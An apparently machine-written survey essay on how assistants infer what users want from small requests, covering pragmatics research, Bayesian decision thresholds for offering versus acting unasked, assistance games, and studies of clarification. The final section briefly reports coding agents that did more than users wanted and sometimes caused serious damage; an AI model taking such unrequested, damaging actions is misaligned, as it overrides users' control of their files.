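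The program had an advantage because visitors to a station booth have only a few likely plans. Even for simple tasks, inferring plans does not explain everything people say. Levesque, in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as a Consequence of Joint Activity*, argues that people working together also intend to do the task as a team, which is why they keep confirming things and asking for clarification. On this view, an expert who asks an apprentice "Is it off now?" is checking the state of the appliance and also keeping their shared work on track.

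### When a plan rests on a false belief

Listeners sometimes notice that a speaker's plan depends on something untrue. When Clark's caller asked whether a restaurant accepted credit cards, one restaurateur said that it did but was closed that night. The question had suggested that she might come that evening, so answering only the question could have sent her on a wasted trip.

Clark links such replies to Jerrold Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*. Kaplan studied questions put to computer databases, where a correct answer can leave a mistaken belief in place. Suppose someone asks which students failed a course last spring, when nobody taught the course that term. "None" is true, but the person will probably conclude that everyone passed. Kaplan wanted the system to correct the mistake by saying that the course did not run.

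Martha Pollack extended the idea from mistaken questions to mistaken plans. Earlier models of plan recognition assumed that the asker and the listener held the same beliefs about what actions would do. Pollack's 1986 paper *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* drops that assumption. It treats a plan as a set of the asker's beliefs and intentions, any of which the listener may think is wrong.

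In one of Pollack's examples, someone wants to stop Tom from reading their mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. But Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to him. A good reply can give the command, but should also warn that it won't keep Tom out. To give that warning, the listener has to understand a plan they know will fail.

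The club secretary's false belief about the assistant is harder to notice. The request for a formula contains no false assumption to correct, and the secretary's plan will work. A listener who checks for false assumptions and failing steps will therefore supply the formula and consider the matter settled.

Allen and Perrault describe a listener who looks beyond the speaker's plan to its goal. A customer asks a store clerk, "Where are the steaks?", and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them, perhaps knowing that the customer had planned to do so. There was nothing wrong with the customer's plan, but the clerk saw another way for the customer to get the steaks.

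### Questions that lead up to something else

These accounts mostly explain one question or request at a time. The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff objected that people also interpret what someone says by what came before it and what it seems to be leading up to. In *Presequences and Indirection* (1988), he examined two recorded conversations in which a listener misunderstood a question beginning with "Do you know" and then realised the mistake.

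In the first, a mother asked her son Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ answered, "Who," because he thought she was about to tell him. When she said she didn't know, he said "Oh" and named several people who would probably be there. Searle's approach would suggest that Russ heard either a question about what he knew or a request for the names, but his first reply fits neither.

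People use preliminary questions in other ways too. "Are you doing anything?" often leads up to an invitation, and the listener's answer can affect what the speaker says next. The speaker usually goes on to invite the listener after a "No" but not after a "Yes".

Schegloff chose misunderstandings because they show one listener interpreting the same words in two ways, with almost everything else unchanged. Two such cases can't show how often people misinterpret ordinary questions, and neither led up to a request. But a question to an assistant about its abilities could easily lead up to one. A secretary who asks "Can you open spreadsheets?" may have a spreadsheet ready and be deciding what to ask for next. If the assistant says only "Yes", the secretary might still ask just for a formula. If it adds that it can edit and combine files, the secretary might ask it to merge them. The question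 therefore gives the assistant a chance to correct a low estimate of its abilities before the secretary settles on a smaller request.

### Adding information and acting unasked

Almost all the extra help in these studies was information. Clark's restaurateurs named other cards, mentioned cheques or said that they were closed. None is reported to have reserved a table because the caller seemed likely to come. However, they had little reason to, since the caller wanted one fact and then said goodbye. The lack of such cases is therefore only weak evidence about what they would have thought acceptable.

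Unwanted information and unwanted actions cause different problems. A caller who didn't need a list of cards loses a few seconds, while one who didn't want a table booked has to cancel it. Clark suggests that merchants who were unsure what the caller meant could give extra information, since it would answer her if she had asked for it and might help her even if she hadn't. An assistant that is unsure can't merge two lists on the same reasoning, because the office clerk who wanted only a formula would be left with an altered file.

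The clerk in the steak example comes closest to acting unasked, but first asks how many the customer wants. The customer can still say they were only comparing prices. The clerk's reply is an offer, so the larger task does not start until the customer agrees.

### Indirect requests to robots

People also make indirect requests to machines. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018), 49 people gave orders to a small wheeled robot run by a hidden operator. Some ordered three courses in a pretend restaurant, and others told it to knock down three towers of cans. The robot understood indirect requests for half of the participants, but for the rest it took them literally, answering "I'd like a salad" by thanking the person for an interesting fact and asking for their order again.

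Across the experiment, 52% of the 295 relevant utterances were indirect. The typical participant made 75% of their requests indirectly in the restaurant, but only 16% when asking for towers of cans to be knocked down. People are used to ordering politely from a waiter, but have no customary way to make the second kind of request.

The literal robot made the work slower. Participants typically needed six utterances to complete the three orders, compared with four with the robot that understood. One person tried about a dozen polite ways of asking for water before "My order is water" worked, then began the remaining orders with the same words.

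In a study by Williams and colleagues, the typical participant made every request indirectly to a robot that understood indirect requests, but only 40% of requests to one that took them literally. All seven people who said they would be more direct next time had used the literal robot, including one who planned to speak to it "very literally, not like a human". The researchers had expected people to prefer indirect requests even after the robot repeatedly misunderstood them, but concluded that their results do not support this.

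Language models can handle "Could I have some water?", so assistants today are unlikely to fail this way. The experiment is still useful because it shows people changing how they speak after a machine fails to understand them, then keeping the first wording that works. It doesn't show them asking for less, because the researchers told them what to order.

### Where an assistant differs from a clerk

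Listeners can infer a lot from a short question partly because they share knowledge with the speaker. A caller knows that a shopkeeper can tell her the closing time, and the shopkeeper knows that she knows, so "Could you tell me what time you close?" is clearly a request. An assistant cannot be as sure when someone asks, "Could you rename all the files in this folder?" The person may want it done now or may be asking whether it is possible.

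Shared knowledge also lets a listener learn from what the speaker did not say. Clark's restaurateurs could assume that a caller who asked only about Master Charge had few other cards, since otherwise she would have asked about credit cards in general. But a caller who had all five cards and wrongly believed that restaurants took only Master Charge would ask the same question, and the restaurateur would draw the wrong conclusion about her.

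An assistant that reasons this way would misunderstand the secretary. It would assume that anyone who wanted a merged list would have asked for one, and conclude that the secretary wanted only a formula. The same reasoning would give the right answer for the office clerk, who knew a merge was possible.

People can make this mistake with one another too. A librarian who took the questions of Taylor's apologetic visitors at face value might have underestimated what they needed. But most people know roughly what a shopkeeper or a station clerk can do, and those abilities change slowly. A user's idea of what an assistant can do may come from a much less capable product. A small request to an assistant is therefore weaker evidence that the user wants only a small thing, and it is weaker still when the user is less likely to have known they could ask for more.

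## Inferring the goal and choosing how much to do

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the probability that a user who makes a small request wants something larger. The best reply depends on that probability and on how bad each possible mistake would be for the user.

### Adding up over what the user may believe

Suppose an assistant receives the request for a formula that marks duplicate names, and cannot tell whether the sender is someone like the club secretary or someone like the clerk. Let $g$ be the user's goal, $b$ their capability belief and $r$ the request. The probability of a goal given the request is

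$$P(g \mid r) = \frac{\sum_b P(g, b)\,P(r \mid g, b)}{\sum_{g'}\sum_b P(g', b)\,P(r \mid g', b)}.$$

The numerator adds up every way a user with goal $g$ could have come to make this request, whether or not their idea of the assistant is accurate. The denominator is the sum of this quantity over all goals.

The numbers in this example are invented. Among users with duplicate names in a list, 60% want a merged list and 40% want only a formula. In both groups, 70% think the assistant only writes text, and 30% know it can edit files. Users who want the merge ask for a formula 80% of the time if they think the assistant only writes text, but 10% of the time if they know it can edit files. Users who want only the formula ask for it 90% of the time.

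| Goal | Belief about the assistant | Share of users | Chance of asking for the formula | Share of users who fit the row and ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged list | Only writes text | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.336 |
| Merged list | Can edit files | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Formula only | Only writes text | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.252 |
| Formula only | Can edit files | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 |

The last column adds up to 0.714, and the two rows for people who want the merge contribute 0.354 of it. The probability that the sender wants the merge is therefore $0.354/0.714$, or about 0.50.

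An assistant that assumes every user knows its full abilities would use only the 10% figure for people who want the merge, and would put the probability that this user wants it at $0.06/(0.06 + 0.36)$, or 0.14. If the assistant knew that this user thought it only wrote text, the probability would be $0.48/(0.48 + 0.36)$, or 0.57. The request is also evidence about the user's belief. Of all users, 70% think the assistant only writes text, but among those who ask for the formula the share is 82%.

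The result would hardly change if users chose their requests more carefully. If everyone always made the best request they could think of, the secretary and the clerk would both ask for the formula every time, and the probability that the user wants a merge would be 0.51. The prior matters much more. If only 20% of users wanted a merge, the probability after the request would be 0.14. The example also assumes that goals and beliefs are independent, which may be wrong, since people who often need merged lists have had more reason to find out whether the assistant can make them.

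### What each reply is worth

To choose a reply, the assistant also needs a value for each outcome. In the invented scale below, 10 means that the user gets exactly what they wanted with no delay. The literal answer is worth 3 to someone like the secretary, because the formula works but they still have to do the merging. An unneeded offer lowers the value by 1.5 points for someone like the clerk, who has to read an extra sentence.

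| Reply | User wants the merge | User wants only the formula | Average if the merge has probability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal answer | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Answer plus offer | 9 | 8.5 | 8.75 |
| Clarifying question first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Merging unasked | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |

If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the merge, the literal answer is worth $10 - 7p$ on average, the offer is worth $8.5 + 0.5p$, and merging unasked is worth $15p - 5$. The offer is better than the literal answer when $p$ is above 0.2. Merging unasked is better than the offer only when $p$ is above 0.93.

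An assistant that wrongly assumes that users are fully informed puts the probability at 0.14 and gives the literal answer. That mistake loses an average of just over 2 points per request. The assistant doesn't need a precise estimate of users' beliefs to avoid it. With the other numbers unchanged, making the offer is still the better choice as long as more than about 7% of users think the assistant only writes text, because an unneeded sentence lowers the score so little.

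In this example, asking a clarifying question is never the best option, because answering and then offering to do more gives the user something useful right away. A clarifying question would do better if the literal request were risky. If the user had asked the assistant to delete every row with a repeated name, carrying out the request before making an offer would do the damage before the user could explain.

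### Costly interruptions and permanent changes

Someone working against a deadline may mind an unneeded offer more. If it costs them $c$ points, the offer beats the literal answer only when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + 6}.$$

A penalty of 1.5 gives the threshold of 0.2, a penalty of 4 raises it to 0.4, and a penalty of 6 raises it to 0.5. At that point, the literal answer and the offer are almost equal in the example. A clarifying question would interrupt this person at least as much as the offer would, so it doesn't become the better choice.

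The threshold for acting unasked depends on what happens to people who didn't want the merge. If the merge is worth $d$ to them, acting beats the offer when

$$p > \frac{8.5 - d}{9.5 - d}.$$

| What the assistant does to someone who wanted only the formula | Value $d$ | Probability needed before acting beats the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula and puts a merged list in a separate new file | 8 | 0.33 |
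| Alters the file, which the user can restore with some trouble | −5 | 0.93 |
| Permanently loses some members' addresses | −50 | 0.98 |

The same 50% chance that the user wants a merge can therefore justify making a separate copy but not changing the original. If the file is confidential, that chance no longer justifies even the copy, because opening the file would already do harm.

These calculations hold only if the assistant merges the lists correctly. Suppose one merge in ten goes wrong, perhaps by dropping one of two members who share a name, and the secretary values a botched merge at −5. Even if the assistant is certain that the secretary wants the lists merged, merging unasked is then worth only 8.5 on average, less than the 9 for an offer that lets the secretary explain how to treat duplicates.

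### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described this way of choosing in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, compares the value of acting ($A$) and not acting ($\neg A$) when the user has a goal ($G$) and when they do not ($\neg G$). Acting is better when the probability of the goal exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)}{[u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)] + [u(A, G) - u(\neg A, G)]}.$$

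The numerator is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, and the denominator is that harm plus the benefit of acting when they do. If the assistant in the mailing-list example could only give the formula or merge the lists, the harm would be 15 and the benefit 7, so the threshold would be $15/22$, or 0.68.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking, which replaces the single threshold with two. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. With the mailing-list payoffs, adding a clarifying question gives thresholds of 0.29 and 0.87. Adding the offer as well widens the range to 0.2–0.93. Each easy way of checking with the user means the system must be surer of the user's goal before it acts without asking.

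Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated from the text of a message whether the reader would want to open their calendar or make an appointment. Its classifier learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut waited, asked the reader or filled in an appointment for them to check. Readers could set the thresholds for these actions themselves.

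Context can change the thresholds. An unwanted action does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should need more confidence before interrupting them. Someone in a rush loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. People reading longer messages wanted more time before help arrived, and LookOut adjusted its delay to the length of the message.

LookOut could also do part of a job. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. When the user's goal is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because a partial result can still be useful and takes little effort to undo.

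Mutlu still teaches Horvitz's paper to interaction design students as the foundational framework for proactive systems. But the framework takes the probability of the goal as given, and LookOut's estimate of that probability did not account for what the user believed about LookOut. The program also kept learning by recording whether people opened the calendar after reading a message. If someone kept appointments on paper because they didn't expect the software to help, LookOut would have inferred that they didn't want help.

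### Inferring goals from mistaken actions

Including the user's beliefs brings the problem closer to inverse planning, which works backwards from people's actions to the goals that would make those actions sensible. Plan recognition programs such as Allen and Perrault's also infer goals from actions, but inverse planning gives each explanation a probability.

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum extended inverse planning to infer beliefs and desires together. In their example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to check a parking spot hidden behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student most wanted a third truck, which sells Mexican food, and thought it might be behind the building. An observer who ignored beliefs would have no reason to think of the Mexican truck,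 because the student never goes near one.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) follows later work by Baker and colleagues in writing this as a formula. In a simplified form, for a goal $g$, a belief $b$ that stays the same and actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, it is

$$P(g, b \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(g, b)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid g, b).$$

A computer can list the possible combinations, give each a starting weight and multiply that weight by the probability of each action it sees. The table for the mailing lists does the same with four combinations and one action. The 2024 paper simplifies the problem by assuming that the person being watched knows their surroundings perfectly, so only the observer is uncertain. An assistant can't assume this about the secretary. *GOMA* (2024) accounts for both the person's uncertainty and the observer's in a robot helper, which uses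 a language model to infer the person's goal from their actions and messages and samples different beliefs the person might hold.

#### Learning the belief first

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimated the two unknowns one at a time. They first used tasks whose goals the program was given to find beliefs about the controls that would make each person's actions sensible. They then used those beliefs to infer what the person intended on tasks whose goals the program was not given.

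Twelve people tried this with Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without help they often crashed, and they seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. The program calculated that their choices better suited a slower version of the game. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program estimated where the player expected the spacecraft to go, then fired the thrusters that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

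In a separate simulation, a program that tried to learn goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the program that learned beliefs first. Even when the goal is known, one task isn't enough to learn the player's beliefs, because any action could be explained by a belief that every key leads straight to that goal. The program needs several tasks with different goals to rule this out.

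An assistant can make a similar inference when a user states their goal. If the secretary wrote, "I need one list with no repeats, so please give me a formula", the assistant could infer from the goal and the request that the secretary thought the assistant couldn't merge the lists. It could then use that belief to interpret later requests that don't state a goal. However, Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs stay the same, whereas the secretary's could change as soon as the assistant edits a file.

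#### Options the person never considered

A Lunar Lander player knows all the keys but misjudges what they do. The secretary's mistake is closer to one in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), where a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because of its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper compared both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

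Freedman and colleagues use a common model in which a person with values $\theta$ chooses option $c$ from a set $C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}.$$

Here $r_\theta(c)$ is how good the option is for that person and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose the best one. If the robot wrongly adds a better option to $C$, it will interpret the person's actual choice as a rejection of that option. Similarly, an assistant that includes "ask for a merge" among the secretary's options will treat the request for a formula as a decision against merging.

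In simulations with randomly chosen sets of options, these errors often did no harm, and the typical robot still chose an equally good plan. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other did not, and the best option was missing from the person's set. In those cases the robot could conclude the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel out on average if they are equally likely in either direction and the person would make the same choice from either set. The clerk meets the second condition, because the clerk would ask for the formula either way, but the secretary does not.

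*I Know What You Meant* (2020) argues that robots will inevitably misjudge a person's options, and should err towards assuming too few. That advice suits the mailing-list example, where the correct probability is 0.50. Assuming that nobody knows about merging gives 0.57, while assuming that everybody does gives 0.14. The advice would be poor for users who mostly know the assistant well. If only 10% of them underestimated it, the correct probability would be 0.22, which is closer to 0.14 than to 0.57.

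### Assistance games

A user can also choose what to ask for by considering how the assistant will interpret it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this situation as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play as well as possible by tracking only the current situation and its probabilities for the person's goal.

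In their example, the person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of both, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which gives up 0.02 at first but gains about 4 later.

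The person can see this only if they know what the robot can make. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) assumes the person is "a full information agent" and uses that assumption to solve such games much more quickly. If the person instead thinks the robot can make only one kind of item at a time, they have no reason to signal that they want both, so they make two staples. The robot infers a clear preference for staples, makes 90 of them and loses the 4 points, although each player has acted sensibly on what they believed. The secretary and an assistant that assumes its users are informed can fail together in the same way.

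*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this assumption. The robot has to infer the person's goal while keeping track of what the person thinks the robot can do. It represents that belief as counts of successes and failures, which it updates after each action. The robot also earns a small reward at each step for how closely the person's belief matches its true abilities. It can fail on purpose to show the person something it cannot do.

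In an experiment with 28 people, a person and a robot collected items from a shopping list that only the person could see. Neither could pick up everything, and the person could not tell the robot what was on the list. The robot treated the person's opinion of it as one more unknown to estimate. The pairs earned more with this method than with a simpler one, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more. The setting was harder than chat in one respect, because chat users can say what they want.

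*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) makes the related point that a robot's actions affect what people believe about it, and so what they do next. The payoffs in the mailing-list example don't include this effect. Even if the secretary declined an offer, they would learn from it that the assistant can edit files, which could improve their next request. Counting that benefit would make the offer more attractive than it appears in the table.

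### Reading too much into a request

In an assistance game, the robot can learn from what the person chose not to do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is trying to teach it. In their example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on grass. A person who doesn't mind grass and isn't thinking about the robot might walk on either the grass or the pavement. A person who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot wrongly expects teaching and sees the person on the pavement, it will be too confident that grass is forbidden.

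Milli and Dragan call a person who simply pursues the goal "literal" and one who tries to inform the robot "pedagogic", and use the same words for robots that expect each kind of person. If $U(H, R)$ is the shared payoff, they prove that

$$U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{ped}}) \ge U(H_{\text{ped}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \ge U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{ped}}).$$

The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot gives the best response to a pedagogic person, so no other robot does better with that person. A pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as a literal person does. The literal robot gives the best response to a literal person. A robot that expects teaching from a literal person therefore does no better than one that misses the teaching of a pedagogic person.

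They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. In half the conditions, people were asked to show a learner which tiles were which. The literal robot inferred the tiles' values better than the pedagogic one when people were simply playing. It also did slightly better when they were trying to teach, though that difference could have been due to chance. This may be partly because people vary, since the pedagogic model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach.

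Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can become better at predicting people's actions while becoming less useful for inferring their goals. For example, an assistant might learn to predict the exact wording of requests for formulas without learning anything about which users want a merge.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend robots that look for signals. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. After two blocks, the person can continue the first shape only by placing a block at the side, but can continue the second by placing one at the side or on top. If a literal robot starts with probability $b$ that the person wants the first shape, then a block at the side can raise that to at most

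$$\frac{2b}{1 + b},$$

however reliably the person chooses good moves. When $b$ is below one third, the result stays below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects signals treats the side block as a sign of the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have placed a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is not quite right.

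Both arguments are reasonable in their own settings, but the secretary is in a worse position than the people in either one. The builder can signal with a side block because both players know the other move was available, whereas the secretary can't signal by leaving out a merge because they don't know they could ask for one.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

It might seem that an assistant could avoid these assumptions by watching a user for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$. The planner includes all the person's errors, including false beliefs. An observer sees only

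$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because the planner that maps wants to behaviour could ignore the wants and produce the same behaviour regardless. We could therefore know exactly what someone would do in every situation and still be unable to rule out anything they might want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they did at every moment, so they never make a mistake. If the true explanation is that someone pursues their goals imperfectly, an almost equally simple one is that they want the opposite and systematically act against their own wishes.

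The request for a formula has explanations of each kind. The sender might want a merge and underestimate the assistant, want a formula and understand the assistant perfectly, or want to avoid formulas and ask for one anyway because they choose badly. The words of the request fit all three, but people reject the last because they already assume that others usually ask for things that serve their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs like this "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree when judging one another's mistakes.

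Despite the proof, an assistant can sometimes work out what a user wants if it makes assumptions about how goals and beliefs lead to requests. In the mailing-list example, these assumptions are the chances of 80%, 10% and 90% that link each goal and belief to a request, and they let the assistant reach a useful answer. Without them, even a million requests for formulas would be compatible with any goal. If the assistant asks users to explain themselves, it still has to assume that people mostly know and say what they want, but that is much safer than assuming they know everything the assistant can do.

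### Evidence that helps

More evidence is useful when people with different goals would produce it at different rates. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this. The odds of the merge after new evidence $e$ are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the user wants the merge:

$$\frac{P(\text{merge} \mid r, e)}{P(\text{formula} \mid r, e)} = \frac{P(\text{merge} \mid r)}{P(\text{formula} \mid r)} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{merge}, r)}{P(e \mid \text{formula}, r)}.$$

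The odds after the request alone are about one to one. The chances in this table are again inventions.

| What the user adds to the request | Chance if they want the merge | Chance if they want only the formula | New probability of the merge | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes rows from two separate lists | 60% | 15% | 0.80 | Answer plus offer |
| Says they are learning to use spreadsheets | 2% | 20% | 0.09 | Literal answer |
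| Says they need to end up with one clean list | 30% | 1% | 0.97 | Merge, if it is safe and reliable |

Pasted context often contains details that users didn't think worth mentioning. Someone who believes the assistant only writes text may paste a few rows to show how the columns look, revealing that there are two lists. A stated reason can be stronger evidence because it describes the goal directly. The assistant shouldn't multiply the effects of both, though, because people who say they need one list are also more likely to paste rows from two. Treating the two as independent evidence would make the assistant too confident about the goal.

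Earlier requests can reveal what the user believes as well as what they want. If the user had the assistant edit a spreadsheet last week, they know it can do so. The probability of the merge then falls from 0.50 to 0.14 for the same request, because this user could have asked for more. If they instead wrote last week, "I know you can't open files", the probability rises to 0.57.

Old requests may also come from a time when the user knew less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves that some methods work when the person's choices improve over time in particular ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The secretary may not improve in this way, because the formula works each time and gives them no reason to try anything else. A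 hundred requests for formulas could then all reflect the same early misunderstanding.

The assistant can also create evidence by acting. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that choose actions so that the person's next move best distinguishes between possible goals. An offer to merge the lists works the same way. The secretary and the clerk used the same words in the same situation, but they will probably respond to the offer differently. Suppose 90% of people who want the merge accept, and 10% of those who wanted only the formula accept out of curiosity or politeness. A yes then raises the probability that the user wants the merge from 0.50 to 0.90.

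That is still below the 0.93 needed for merging unasked, but the threshold no longer applies once the user has said yes. The −5 was the value of a merge that someone neither wanted nor agreed to. A curious user who accepts may not need the merged list, but they know the assistant is about to change the file and have had a chance to stop it. Pasting a second list also makes the merge more likely, but it doesn't give the user that chance.

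## What happens when assistants ask, offer or act unasked

An assistant that gets the club secretary's request for a formula could ask what the formula is for, offer to merge the two lists, or merge them straight away. In tests and real use, assistants have rarely asked. Coding agents, which can change files and run commands, have sometimes done more than the user wanted and occasionally caused serious damage.

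### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

"Who played Annie?" has several right answers because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable interpretation. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another.

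| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
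| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models labeled most of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, which encourages a model to pick one meaning and answer without asking.

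The models' recognition of ambiguity looks weaker when clear questions are included. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of ambiguous questions ambiguous but also 68% of clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with gaps of about 24 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more than any other model, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Getting it to ask more would therefore produce many unnecessary questions. Most of the models asked even less when Su and Cardie also gave them relevant Wikipedia passages.

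All ten models are old, and the instruction to answer may have discouraged questions. A wrong guess about a film also matters little to the user. The secretary's request has only one meaning, so even a model that asked about every ambiguous request would answer it literally.

### Questions in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied who asks whom for clarification in real chats from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with conversations in which a person played the assistant, and used a language model to label each turn.

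| Share of turns | AI assistant | Person playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User restates a request | 5% | 4% |

AI assistants clarified in 2% of turns and their users in 6%, a gap the paper emphasises. But people playing assistants clarified no more often than the AI did, so the 2% alone doesn't show that AI assistants ask too little. The tasks also differed, so any comparison is rough.

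The gap was much larger for follow-up questions. Users of AI assistants asked 15.6 times as many as the assistants did, while users talking to a person asked 1.7 times as many as that person did. An offer such as "Shall I merge the lists for you?" would probably count as a follow-up question, so human assistants may have made more such offers than AI assistants did.

The AI assistants tended to add material instead of asking what the user meant. A user who requests a story, for example, might get a plan for writing one and then a sample story. This covers several possible meanings of the request, but the user has to read all of it.

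Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They chose the requests by predicting whether the user would go on to correct the assistant, ask for clarification, follow up or do none of these. When no question was necessary, the models they tested behaved as the test required 96% of the time, but they asked the right kind of question in only 2% of the other cases. Some of those cases are debatable. For example, the test treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, so a model that lists the common causes fails, although many people would be satisfied with the list.

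### Training an assistant to ask

Standard training scores each reply separately, so a finished draft tends to beat a question even if the user will then spend ten minutes correcting the draft. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to take the rest of the conversation into account. A second model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The score for a reply $m$ was the average over these continuations:

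$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the simulated user's goal and $f$ is one way the conversation might continue. $R$ rewards a good final result and an engaging conversation, and penalizes length. A question can score well if the answer improves what comes later.

In one simulated conversation, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested, and the final function was wrong. The trained model first asked about a few such choices and then wrote a function that passed every test.

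Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant. Each person used the original model, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained model. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original.

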